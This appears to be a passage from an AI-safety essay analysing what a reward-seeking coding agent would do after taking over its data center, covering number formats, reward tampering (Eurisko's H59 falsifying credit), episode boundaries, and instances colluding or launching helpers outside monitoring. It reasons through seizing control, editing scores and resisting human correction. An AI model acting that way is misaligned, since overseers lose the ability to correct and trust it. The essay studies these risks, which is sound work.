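A field of fixed size has a top value because it has only so many states. Thirty-two bits allow 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion, and the highest number they can represent depends on the format. The usual signed integer uses one bit for the sign and ends at 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. In the programming language Java, adding one to this gives −2,147,483,648, the lowest value in the format, as Runestone Academy's *Integer Min and Max* explains. Programmers call this overflow. In the language C, according to the free-software project GNU, the standard allows a program to do anything after such an overflow, including crash. An agent that raised an integer score one point at a time could therefore end up with the lowest possible score, or crash the program, by adding one point too many.

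Floating-point formats can store much larger numbers. They work like scientific notation, with some significant digits and an exponent. The largest ordinary value is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in 32 bits and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ in 64 bits. These formats give up some precision to get that range. A 32-bit float keeps 24 significant binary digits, so above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can't represent every whole number. The next one it can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result halfway between the two, which rounds back down, so a counter that goes up by 1 each time gets stuck at 16,777,216.

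*Avoid Floating Point Counters* (2012) shows this with a short C program. The stored value stops at 16,777,216, but the program prints 16,777,217, probably because the processor did the last addition in a wider register before printing. So an agent that wanted the printed number would count one more point than an agent that wanted the stored number. If the coding agent's field held a running total and the agent earned a point every second, a 32-bit float would stop counting after 194 days, although the format can store numbers 10³¹ times larger. A 64-bit float would keep counting for about 285 million years.

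Many programs have a special value, infinity, above the largest ordinary one. In Java, for example, multiplying the largest 32-bit float by 20 produces infinity (Bhandari, 2012). Apache's *Storing values of one numeric data type in columns of another* describes a database that rejects a number just above the 32-bit ceiling and reports an error. Another database, according to its manual, *Numeric data types*, ranks infinity above every ordinary number, and ranks "not a number", the marker for meaningless results such as zero divided by zero, above infinity. An agent that took "highest" to mean whatever this database ranks highest would want its score to be "not a number". The coding agent's training couldn't have ruled out this strange goal, since no score went above 1.

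### One write

An agent that controls the database can set the field to 1.0, 3.4 × 10³⁸ or infinity with a single instruction, and all three take the same effort. If the agent regards 1.0 as the highest possible score, the number format hardly matters, because both floating-point formats can represent 1.0 exactly.

Some software lets a user change a stored value without owning the machine. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly.

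Once the agent has written the number, it only has to keep it there. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has no motive to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state. An agent that has filled and locked the field is in much the same position. Bostrom's argument for endless precautions still applies, because the lock could fail, but protecting a stored number takes fewer resources than protecting a wire. A billion copies of a 32-bit field fit in four gigabytes. If the agent treats the copies as backups, a few thousand would be enough. If it counts each copy as another success, it has a reason to build as many disks as it can.

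### Two early cases

Douglas Lenat ran into a problem of this kind around 1980. His *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that invented rules of thumb for making discoveries and used them to invent more. The program stored a score called Worth for each rule and concept. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports that scores ran up to 1,000, and that the score of one weapon in a war game fell from 500 to 100 as Eurisko tried it out.

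One of the first rules that Eurisko invented, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team was excited but couldn't at first see why it scored so highly. Whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

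Eurisko favored rules with a high Worth, and one rule, H59, got a high Worth by falsifying the record of credit for discoveries, though H59 didn't want anything. The case is good evidence that selection on a stored score can favor interference with the score's inputs, and that safeguards fail when the program they constrain can edit them. An AI that had taken over would face no safeguards that it couldn't edit.

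The other case is less well documented. Robert Feldt used genetic programming, which improves programs by random variation and selection, to evolve software that brakes landing aircraft with a cable. Each program's score was the total of its penalties for faults such as braking too hard, so a perfect score was zero. In an often-told story about this work, one program applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which gave the program a perfect score for a landing that would have wrecked the plane.

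*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) reports more ordinary results. Feldt kept the best program from each of 80 runs and tested it on 10,000 simulated landings. The best failed 392 times and the worst 3,609 times, mostly because they pulled too hard on the aircraft or the pilot, or stopped the plane too late. The overflow is not among these results, so it is safer to treat it as an anecdote. Feldt did warn that the environment evaluating the programs had to be free of errors, because every program depends on it.

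### Judging the future by today's reward function

An agent that can change its reward function doesn't always gain by doing so. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The developers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. The reward at each step is

Rₜ = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

where D and K are stored settings that can each be +1 or −1. The developers intend D = +1 and K = −1, but the program starts with the settings the wrong way round. A user in the grid corrects them if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip either setting by stepping on a certain tile.

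The observed reward is what this formula gives with its actual settings, and the intended reward is what it would give with the settings the developers intended. Suppose the grid contains two rocks and one diamond. Three agents would behave as follows.

| Agent | What it does | Observed reward per step at the end | Intended reward per step at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes observed reward | Sets both D and K to +1 and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
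| Judges by its present settings and protects them | Avoids the user and gathers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Judges by its present settings and ignores later changes to them | Passes the user, accepts the correction and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that maximizes observed reward adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, where Sₜ is the state of the grid at step t and Θₜ is the settings in force at that step. It can make this sum larger by changing the settings. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different rule in 2007, for programs that can rewrite their own code. At step k, an agent following it adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), scoring every future state with its current settings. If its initial settings reward rocks, flipping the diamond tile would not make a diamond in the goal area worth any more under those settings.

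Whether such an agent resists correction depends on how it plans. If it foresees that new settings would change its later actions, it has a reason to keep the old ones, so it avoids the user. It has no such reason if it plans as though it will always act on its present settings. Judging by the present reward function therefore removes the agent's motive to inflate the reward, but can leave it with a motive to stop people from fixing that function.

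The result depends on an assumption that Everitt and colleagues state explicitly, that the reward function scores the state of the world and not its own settings. An agent that wants a high stored value violates the spirit of this assumption, because it cares about part of the reward machinery. Suppose the program saves each reward in a field that the agent can reach. By the agent's present standard, a future in which the field holds 3.4 × 10³⁸ is better than any arrangement of stones. The agent would not care whether the number came from diamonds, from altered settings or from typing it in itself. Judging the future by its present goal gives it no reason to avoid tampering, because that goal is about the field.

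The stored-value agent could still be easier to satisfy, because it can leave all the diamonds in the ground. An agent that judges by its present settings and values diamonds would want more of them as long as the goal area had room. In a world much larger than the grid, that might take a great deal of digging.

### What counts as the same field

Database software can move a field to another part of a disk, and administrators can move a whole database to another machine. If this happened during training, an agent that cared only about one spot on one disk would sometimes have had no reason to pass its tests. Training would then favor a goal defined by the field's role, such as "wherever the training program looks up my score." After takeover, the agent could choose which location plays that role.

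The field's value can also be stored in several places. A typical database first records a change in a log, then updates a copy in memory, and later updates the disk. Other servers may also hold copies. For a moment, one of these can contain 0.9 while another contains 1.0. An agent that started out with a simple idea of "the field" would have to work out which of them it cares about.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the general problem. An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and if it adopts a better model, those things may no longer be there. de Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms aren't clearly defined objects. Before the agent can plan, it has to find out what its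 goal means in the new model.

A goal about the agent's own inputs avoids this problem, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds such a goal unsatisfactory for designers, who care about the world rather than a reward signal. It doesn't help the coding agent either, because the field was never one of its inputs. An AI that had taken over could also replace its own sensors, a case de Blanc leaves for others to solve.

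### Does a wider field make more reward possible?

de Blanc also proposes a way to translate a goal, and tries it on a robot in a corridor. The robot believes the corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five positions.

The method matches each new position with one or more old ones so that either model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible. It uses only the structure of the two models, not the positions' labels. A computer search of possible matchings paired the two left ends and the two right ends, and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old inner ones. The robot would therefore go to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect.

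The corridor can equally model a very small field, with its four positions as the numbers 0 to 3 and a move right as adding one. Replacing the field with a wider one that holds 0 to 4 is then the same as lengthening the corridor. Suppose the agent values each number in the old field at face value.

| Number in the new field | Old number that de Blanc's method matches to it | Value to an agent that translates its old goal | Value to an agent that applies "higher is better" directly |
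|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 2, about equally | about 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The translating agent can't gain from a wider field. The value it gives to any new number is an average of the values it gave to old numbers, which can't exceed the largest of them. If it has already written 3 into the old field, the new field can't give it anything more. If somebody else widened the field and left the 3 in place, the agent would regard this as a loss and write a 4, which would make it as well off as before. In effect, it wants the field to be full, however large it is.

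The agent that directly applies "higher is better" gains from a wider field, so it would widen the field itself. A more literal agent might keep valuing 3 at 3 but have no value defined for 4, because nothing in its old goal refers to that number. It would have to decide how to value 4 before it could decide whether widening the field was worth the effort.

A trained AI might not translate its goal as de Blanc suggests. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it works only for small models with a limited number of states. The coding agent's training gives no direct evidence either way, because no change in the field's width ever affected its scores. If the agent simply wants the field to read 1.0, the score for a perfect repair, it has no use for a wider one. A wider field matters only if the agent has learned that 2 would be better than 1.

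The agent would also have to decide how to read the field. The 32 bits that represent 1.0 as a floating-point number represent 1,065,353,216 if a program reads them as an integer. The agent could therefore raise the value about a billionfold by changing the format, without altering any bits. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with rewards that depend on an agent's beliefs. One model might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behavior under the second.

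For an agent that does want higher numbers, widening the field takes few resources at first. In PostgreSQL, according to *Numeric Types*, changing a column from a 4-byte to an 8-byte integer raises the maximum from about 2.1 billion to about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. Another column type allows 131,072 digits before the decimal point, and a number that long takes up only about 66 kilobytes. To go further, the agent would have to rewrite the database software and eventually build more memory. By then it would care very little about the original field and would behave almost exactly like an agent that wants the largest possible number.

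## What would it do if it wants a high return on its episode?

An agent that wants a high return wants the training program to compute a high return, so it cares about wires and database fields only because they feed that computation. The return covers one episode, a particular stretch of the agent's own activity, so its behavior after takeover depends on how the program adds up the rewards in that episode and when the episode ends.

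### How high can a return go?

Even if no single reward can exceed 1, the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow an action, can be capped at 1, capped at 100 or unbounded, depending on how often rewards arrive and on the discount γ.

With a single score at the end of the episode and γ = 1, as is usual for language models, the return can't exceed 1. Once the coding agent has made sure that the training program will read a 1.0, it has nothing more to gain, however long it keeps the episode open.

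Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. If γ = 0.99, its return after n steps is 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which approaches 100 as n grows. If γ = 1, its return is n, so an agent that can stop the episode from ending can make its return as large as it likes.

| Steps the agent adds after takeover | One final score | A reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 | A reward of 1 per step, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
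| 100 | 1 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.996 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | just under 100 | 1,000,000 |

The discounted agent gains little from a very long episode, since all the rewards after the thousandth step together add less than 0.005 to its return. The discount also limits how much reward it would give up in order to take over. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step, for a return of 90, and seizing the data center takes some steps without any reward before the perfect rewards begin. With ten such steps the return is 90.4, which is still an improvement, but with eleven it falls to 89.5 and the agent would rather keep working.

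The undiscounted agent would accept any number of lost steps if it could add enough steps afterward. Once in control, it would need power and repairs for as long as it could keep the episode going. It could also use faster computers, because more steps per second means more reward per second. An agent that wanted the largest *share* of the possible return could instead cut its episode to one step, collect a reward of 1 out of a possible 1, and stop.

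### When does the episode end?

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode." The intuitive episode is whatever natural-looking unit the developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for not planning ahead. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update depends on anything that happens after July 1.

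Carlsmith's example is a game in which an agent can either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. If training really optimizes reward for only one day at a time, it should produce an agent that takes the point. Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents in games like this in 2020. A basic policy-gradient method, which strengthens actions according to the reward that follows them, produced agents that took the point. Q-learning, another common method, sometimes produced agents that gave the points away almost 90% of the time. This happened because Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that have come with each action. An agent that usually gives has usually also received 10 points from the day before, and those points count toward its average for giving.

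Choosing among finished models can have a similar effect. If developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games each and keep whichever does best in the last game, an agent benefits from sacrificing earlier games to do better in the last one, even if each game is officially a separate episode.

Redwood Research notes that an episode, meaning the actions that share one reward, need not match a single transcript. If the developers train the coding agent to check its own repairs and score the checking separately, the checking is a different episode. If they give one score to a project that fifty instances of the agent worked on, the work of all fifty is in the same episode.

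An agent that regards one repair job as its episode needs control only until the training program has computed the return for that job. It therefore has little time to take over and little to protect afterward. Redwood Research thinks an agent might instead regard its whole deployment as a single episode if the developers keep training it on its real work and score each action by its contribution to that deployment. After a takeover, that agent would decide when the deployment ended.

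### The return on a single action

Training strengthens each action according to the return that follows it. An AI could therefore come to want a high return on its current action rather than a high reward for the episode. Redwood Research points out that these two goals lead to the same behavior if the only reward comes at the end.

Wanting a high total for the episode and wanting a high return on the current action lead to different behavior if some rewards arrive before the episode ends. Suppose the coding agent can earn up to 0.4 for finding a bug and up to 0.6 for fixing it. It finds the bug slowly, earns 0.1, and takes over while working on the fix. An agent that wants a high total for the episode would go back and change the 0.1 to 0.4, but one that wants a high return on its current action would leave the 0.1 alone, because that return counts only rewards still to come.

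Redwood Research calls actions "terminal allies" if they unconditionally work toward the same thing. If an AI wants a high return on the whole episode, all its actions in that episode are terminal allies. If each action instead aims only for its own return, no two of them are, which should make a takeover harder because it is nearly impossible to take over the world in one action.

The protection is weaker than it sounds. With ordinary discounting, the AI is willing at each step to leave the next choice to its later self, because at both steps it weighs the rewards still to come in the same proportions. Conflicts between actions come mostly from details of training, such as a cap on how much one update can change an action's probability.

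After a takeover, the discounted version of this agent always has more near-term reward to secure, like Ring and Orseau's learner with its moving window. At step 1,000, the rewards of the next few hundred steps matter as much to its current action as the opening rewards did to its first. At any moment, though, it cares very little about the distant future.

### What a new instance wants

AI companies run many instances of the same model at once. Suppose one instance of the coding agent takes over, gives itself a 1.0 and finishes its episode. If a second instance then starts up, it would care about the return on its own episode, not the first instance's. It would give itself a 1.0 too, even if that meant overwriting the first instance's score.

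A similar problem can arise before the takeover is complete. Redwood Research considers an instance that secretly launches a helper outside the developers' monitoring. The helper probably concludes that nobody will train on what it does, so it has no clear reason to help the instance that launched it, or to do anything in particular. The first instance might find a way around this, or the helper might cooperate anyway out of something like habit.

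Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town if he pays on arrival. Once in town, the man has no selfish reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. Similarly, an AI that ends up controlling the reward system has no selfish reason to reward the actions that put it in control. Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning should in theory produce agents that wouldn't pay the driver. But an AI in control could give out perfect scores with almost no effort, so even a slight regard for the other actions, or a rough habit of honoring useful bargains when doing so is easy, might be enough for it to reward them.

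Even if the winners do give out high reward, each instance may prefer to let the others take the risks. Suppose a takeover is almost certain to succeed whatever one instance does. Helping carries a 5% chance that people catch the instance and give it 0, and honest work earns 0.9. If the winners give everyone a 1, an instance that helps can expect 0.95 and one that holds back gets 1, so each would hold back. If the winners reward only the helpers and the rest keep their 0.9, helping is better. The winners would then need to work out who had really helped, and they might get it wrong. Redwood Research does not find any of these obstacles very reassuring.

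*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents running separately at OpenAI worked together for days to get a scoring system to accept their cheats. They kept trying even after they had found the answers, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). So separate instances can cooperate against a grader, but they may not have cared about each other's scores, since a cheat that worked would have helped them all.

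An AI might also count the rewards of every instance that shares its weights as its own. Woodruff and Mallen (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, call this beyond-episode reward-seeking and consider it more dangerous than on-episode reward-seeking, though somewhat less likely to result from training. After a takeover, a second instance with this goal would protect the first one's score. If the AI wanted the largest possible total, each additional instance with a perfect score would add to it, so the AI would have a use for all the computers it could build.

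Woodruff and Mallen also argue that the narrower goal can easily turn into the broader one. The two differ only in whose reward counts, so notes that one instance leaves for another might be enough to cause the shift. A small shift barely changes what an instance does within its own episode, so the instance has little reason to resist. Interaction between episodes in training can counteract this shift, because an instance that helps another often loses some of its own reward. After a takeover, that pressure would be gone unless the AI chose to keep it.

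### Scores that people can revise

A score might still be changed after the training program has used it, a possibility the analysis so far leaves out. Cotra (2022) describes such a case in *Without specific countermeasures*. A company trains a model called Alex, partly on human ratings, and then puts a huge number of copies to work on research. People keep rating the results but understand less and less of what the copies are doing. Cotra argues that if Alex cares about the number that the company's data center ultimately records for an episode, it would eventually benefit from seizing the data center, editing the number, and defending the building against people who want to come back and enter a very negative one.

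The argument depends on the word "ultimately," because developers can change a reward after giving it. If they discover a month after a task that Alex cheated, the easiest response is to replace the old reward with a large negative one and run the update again. They might even do this routinely, giving a provisional score at once and correcting it as they learn how the work turned out. Training would then favor whatever ends up with a high score after all the corrections. An agent trained this way might accept a low score today for a high one later. Cotra expects that punishing failed attempts to seize control would teach Alex to be patient.

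Such an agent may need to keep control indefinitely even if its return can't exceed 1. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody would lower the score, the score would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. The agent might be able to end this risk if it cares about the score that the last update uses, because it could run that update and then destroy the training program. But if it cares about the recorded score, it has to guard the record for as long as anyone might change it.

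This conclusion requires the agent to care about the score itself. An agent that had learned to care about something the scores tracked, such as people not coming to harm, would gain nothing by editing the scores. Corrections during training also can't come after training ends. If training lasted six months, an agent that wants its score to be high after six months and an agent that wants it to be high forever would have behaved identically, so the corrections alone don't make it likely that the agent wants a high score forever.

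A reader of Steven Byrnes's *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* raised a related objection. The reader argued that rewards respond to actions within some bounded time, so sneaky attempts to gain power should appeal to an AI only if they pay off within that time, which is currently short. Byrnes agreed that he was imagining a longer span. He was thinking mainly of a future kind of AI that plans more like people, who can find a plan attractive because of consequences decades away. His answer therefore applies less to language models trained on short tasks.

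### What the goal means when nobody is training the AI

After an AI takes over, the training program may no longer be running, which would leave the AI no return to raise. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) distinguishes an AI that wants the training process to reinforce it from one that wants to do whatever that process would reinforce if it were still running. The second AI has a "platonic" goal in Carlsmith's sense, so it can keep writing code that would have passed the old tests.

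An AI that wants reinforcement would have to restart the training program and run it on itself. Giving every attempt a perfect score would not be enough under GRPO, because equal scores leave the weights unchanged. To be sure of reinforcement, the AI would need some other attempt to score badly.

An AI could also take "reward" to mean the approval of whatever is currently checking its work. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking includes this, since it counts a monitor that watches a model in ordinary use as a kind of grader. This goal still makes sense when the AI isn't being trained, but only as long as there is a monitor, and an AI that had taken over would control the monitor too.

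Redwood Research describes several other ways in which a reward-seeker might respond. It might imagine the most likely way it could still be in training, and act as though that were true. One reason to expect this, according to Redwood Research, is that an AI that relaxes whenever it believes training is over will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. This pressure may be weak, though, if the AI later becomes more confident that training is over than it ever was during training. The coding agent, for example, might suppose that its seizure of the data center is a test. If it expected the testers to reward good conduct, its best move would be to hand the data center back.

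Or the AI might fall back on other motives. Suppose its desire for reward is nine times as strong as everything else it cares about, but counts only in proportion to the probability it assigns to being in training. At 50%, the desire for reward still easily outweighs the other motives, but below about 11% they outweigh it. Redwood Research suggests that an AI with a few decent motives might behave better once it felt sure that nobody was scoring it, while one with a slight desire for power might behave much worse.

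The AI might also reflect on what it wants. In training, "make the reward high" was a clear and successful aim. Once the AI sees that its own work has transformed the world and knows that nobody trains on what it does, it can no longer use that aim to decide what to do. Redwood Research calls the outcome of such reflection highly unpredictable, but sees reasons for it to favor longer-term goals. An instance with an ambitious long-term goal has good reason to recruit later instances, whereas one that wants only its current reward has little interest in what they want. The ambitious instance can recruit them through shared notes, message channels or common code, so its goal may need to arise only once.

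Redwood Research cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X as an example of a trait spreading between instances of an AI. This is evidence that an odd trait can spread among instances that read each other's output. It is much less clear whether a goal that requires long-term planning would spread as easily.

Long-term goals may also gain influence without changing. Redwood Research makes this point about AIs that want to be the ones doing the work after training. Once developers have put such an AI to use, it can't gain much more in the near term, so a small concern for its influence in the distant future begins to guide its choices. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose return has a maximum. Suppose the coding agent values a perfect return at 0.99 and some ambitious project, such as settling other planets, at 0.01. While people supervise it, the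 project hardly matters, because a small risk to its return outweighs the project's value. After a takeover, the return is at its maximum, and almost every remaining choice affects only the project.

### Would it use force for something so cheap?

An agent that wants one perfect score for one repair job seems to have little reason to take over the world, since people could give it the score. Redwood Research shares some of this skepticism, but argues that a sufficiently capable AI might still prefer force because it is more reliable than depending on people, who make mistakes, change their minds, and might be fighting each other for power.

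The chance of success that would make a takeover worth attempting depends on the maximum reward it could bring. Suppose a failed takeover earns 0. If the coding agent expects a score of 0.9 from honest work and 1 from a successful takeover, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If people offer it a score of 1 for honest work and it trusts them to deliver 99.9% of the time, the chance has to be above 99.9%. But an undiscounted agent that expects 900 from an honest episode of 1,000 steps, and could stretch the episode to a million steps after a takeover and earn 1 on each, needs only a chance above 0.09%.

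Elliott Thornley, who proposes training AIs to avoid gambling with their own resources, replied to Redwood Research with a similar calculation. The AI in his example gets 99.97% of the greatest possible satisfaction from pay worth $800, so it would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. He concedes that force may eventually become the most reliable option even for this AI, but hopes people could get a lot of useful work out of it first. His AI is designed to be safer than the coding agent, whose threshold would be as high only if it trusted people to the same degree.

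Even an agent with a goal that takes few resources has a reason to seize control, because control makes it more certain to reach the goal, but it has a weaker reason to keep control afterward. If the agent regards its score as settled once the training program has computed the return, it needs the data center for perhaps an hour and can then give it up. If it believes that people could still revise the score, it has to stop them from getting the data center back.

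## What would it do if it wants the number itself to be as large as possible?

According to *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a forum post, a superintelligent AI rewarded for making paperclips would instead raise its reward number in a loop, because that is easier. It would lose interest in everything else and in effect "brick" itself.

That could be right for an AI that is content with the largest value its storage format allows. But an AI that cares about the size of the number would see the format as an obstacle. It would move the number into longer and longer rows of bits, and it could use all the matter and energy it could turn into memory. Suppose the coding agent came out of training with this goal and now runs the data center.

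### What one more bit adds

The largest whole number that n bits can hold in ordinary binary is 2ⁿ − 1, written as n ones. Eight bits reach 255 and nine reach 511. Each added bit doubles this maximum and adds 1, and doubling the memory roughly squares it.

Adding 1 in a loop is a very slow way to make the number large. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. If each had added 1 to a counter, the counter would now hold about 10¹²⁰, which fits in 399 bits, or 50 bytes. The agent could store a larger number by setting 400 bits to 1. It would run out of memory to fill long before it ran out of time.

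Lloyd also estimated that the universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits using every degree of freedom of every particle, or about 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity is counted as well. Lloyd cautioned that an accurate version of the second figure has to wait for a full quantum theory of gravity.

| Memory | Bits | Decimal digits in the largest number it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| One 64-bit field | 64 | 20 |
| One gigabyte | 8 × 10⁹ | 2.4 billion |
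| All computers in 2001, on Lloyd's high estimate | 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| All matter in the universe | 10⁹⁰ | 3 × 10⁸⁹ |
| All matter, energy and gravity | 10¹²⁰ | 3 × 10¹¹⁹ |

The agent couldn't get close to the last two rows. Cosmic expansion puts distant galaxies out of reach, and the agent would need some matter for its own computers and factories. So the goal has a physical limit, but it is so high that the agent would keep wanting more memory until it got there.

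### It depends on the notation

All this assumes that the agent writes its number in binary. The expression 9^9^9^9, where ^ means "to the power of" and the calculation starts from the right, takes up seven characters, or 56 bits of plain text. The number of digits in its value is itself about 370 million digits long. By Lloyd's estimate of its capacity, the universe could not store that value in binary.

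Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, introduces a talk on big numbers by giving two volunteers fifteen seconds to write the largest whole number they can on a card. Once, a boy filled his card with 9s and lost to a girl who wrote a row of 9s raised to the power 999. Both notations can express a number of any size, but the girl's is far more concise. An agent with limited memory also has to write the largest number it can, but its limit is the number of bits it can store rather than time.

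The most powerful notation in the contest is a computer program. Aaronson's example is the Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols following a short list of rules. Some of these machines halt and others run forever. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n internal states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. BB(5) is 47,176,870.

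The sixth busy beaver number is unknown and vastly larger. Researchers proved a lower bound in 2022 with so many digits that writing one on every atom in the universe would make no measurable progress toward writing it out, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). In 2025 a contributor known as mxdys raised the bound to 2 tetrated to 2 tetrated to 2 tetrated to 9, as Aaronson reported in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*. Tetration is repeated exponentiation, so 2 tetrated to 4 is 2^2^2^2, or 65,536. The 2025 bound was still the record in February 2026, according to *BB(6)* (2026), a page kept by bbchallenge, the group that searches for these machines.

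*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of 2.32 × 10¹⁷ six-state machines, so a 58-bit label can pick out any one of them. If the agent reads the label as "the number of steps this machine takes," then 58 bits can represent a number too large for any physical memory to store in binary.

If the agent wrote its number as a program, it would look for the program of a given length that produces the largest number and then halts. A program that never halts produces no number, so the agent would need proof that its candidate halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. Dos Santos and colleagues counted 1,094 six-state Turing machines that, as of August 2026, nobody had shown to halt or to run forever.

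One of these, called Antihydra, in effect keeps two numbers, which start at 0 and 4. In each round, the first number goes up by 2 if the second is even and down by 1 if it is odd, and then the second grows by about half. The machine halts if the first number would fall below zero. Since even and odd seem to come up about equally often, the first number should drift upward and the machine should run forever, but nobody has proved it. An agent that used this notation would do a great deal of mathematics. It would still want memory, because longer programs can name larger numbers. But it could not be sure it had found the best long program, since, as Aaronson notes, the value of BB(643) cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

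The agent can't avoid choosing a notation by aiming for the largest number that any notation can name, as Aaronson explains. Consider "one plus the biggest whole number nameable with 1,000 characters of English text." By definition, no text of 1,000 characters can name that number, yet this phrase names it in about 80. This is the Berry paradox, and it means that "as large as possible" is undefined until the agent fixes a precise notation. Any notation it fixes can then be surpassed, because for each class of machines, mathematicians can define a more powerful class whose busy beaver numbers grow faster.

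If the agent is free to reinterpret its symbols, the goal becomes trivial. It could decide that the 1.0 already in the database stands for BB(1,000,000), and it would have nothing left to do until it thought of a larger definition. The coding agent's training never involved reinterpreting symbols, because the training program always read scores as plain numbers in one format. An agent that extended that practice in the simplest way would probably keep reading bits as ordinary binary and try to get more memory to store a larger number.

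### Three ways to value a larger number

How hard the agent would push for another bit also depends on how much more it values a larger number. It might value the number in proportion to its size, in proportion to its logarithm (so each extra bit adds the same value), or only up to a cap.

Suppose the agent has filled 64 bits with ones and can take a gamble with a 51% chance of gaining one more bit and a 49% chance of reducing the number to 0.

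| How the agent values the number | Value of 64 ones | Expected value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 1.84 × 10¹⁹ | 0.51 × 3.69 × 10¹⁹ = 1.88 × 10¹⁹ | Accepts |
| By its logarithm | 64 | 0.51 × 65 ≈ 33 | Refuses |
| Up to a cap of 2⁶⁴ − 1 | 1.84 × 10¹⁹ | 0.51 × 1.84 × 10¹⁹ = 0.94 × 10¹⁹ | Refuses |

The proportional agent would accept the same gamble every time, and each choice would be correct given its goal. After ten rounds, its expected number is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that it has anything left is about 0.1%. After a hundred rounds, its expected number is about seven times what it started with, and it has almost certainly lost everything.

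An agent that values reward in proportion to the number would accept very poor odds for more memory. Going from 64 bits to 128 squares the largest number it can store, so it would stake everything on any chance better than about one in 18 billion billion. The coding agent that wanted a perfect score needed a 90% chance of success to attempt a takeover when honest work earned 0.9. If the proportional agent expected a gigabyte of ones after a takeover, it would try at almost any odds. Even if people gave it that gigabyte, it would risk losing it for a remote chance at two gigabytes.

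An agent that wants one wire kept on always benefits from another backup, but for the proportional agent, a backup takes up memory that could have made the number longer. Splitting 64 bits into two copies of a 32-bit number cuts the largest number it can store from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ to 4.3 × 10⁹, so the agent would rather keep one 64-bit number even if it had a 99% chance of losing it. Adding bits also matters far more than holding the number for longer. If the agent values size multiplied by time, holding a number with 60 extra bits for one second is worth as much as holding the original for 37 billion years.

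The logarithmic agent is more cautious about gambling for a single bit. With 64 bits, it needs a chance above 98.5% before it will risk them all for a 65th. But it values memory in proportion to the amount, just as the proportional agent values the number, so it would accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling its memory and a 49% chance of losing it all. It would also want all the memory it could reach. Only the capped agent stops expanding, though it still has Bostrom's reason to guard what it has.

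In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a way of valuing gambles reckless if it recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. They call it timid if it permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The proportional agent is reckless, and the capped agent is timid once it reaches its cap. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory is reckless, timid, or violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. We would want an AI that had taken over to be timid, even though timidity looks like a flaw in a theory of what people should value.

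### When the expected value doesn't exist

An agent that values larger numbers without limit can face gambles that have no finite value. Suppose a gamble gives one bit with probability 1/2, two bits with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. The outcome of k bits adds 2⁻ᵏ × (2ᵏ − 1) to the proportional agent's expected number. These contributions are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching 1, so their sum grows without limit. The logarithmic agent values the same gamble at only two bits.

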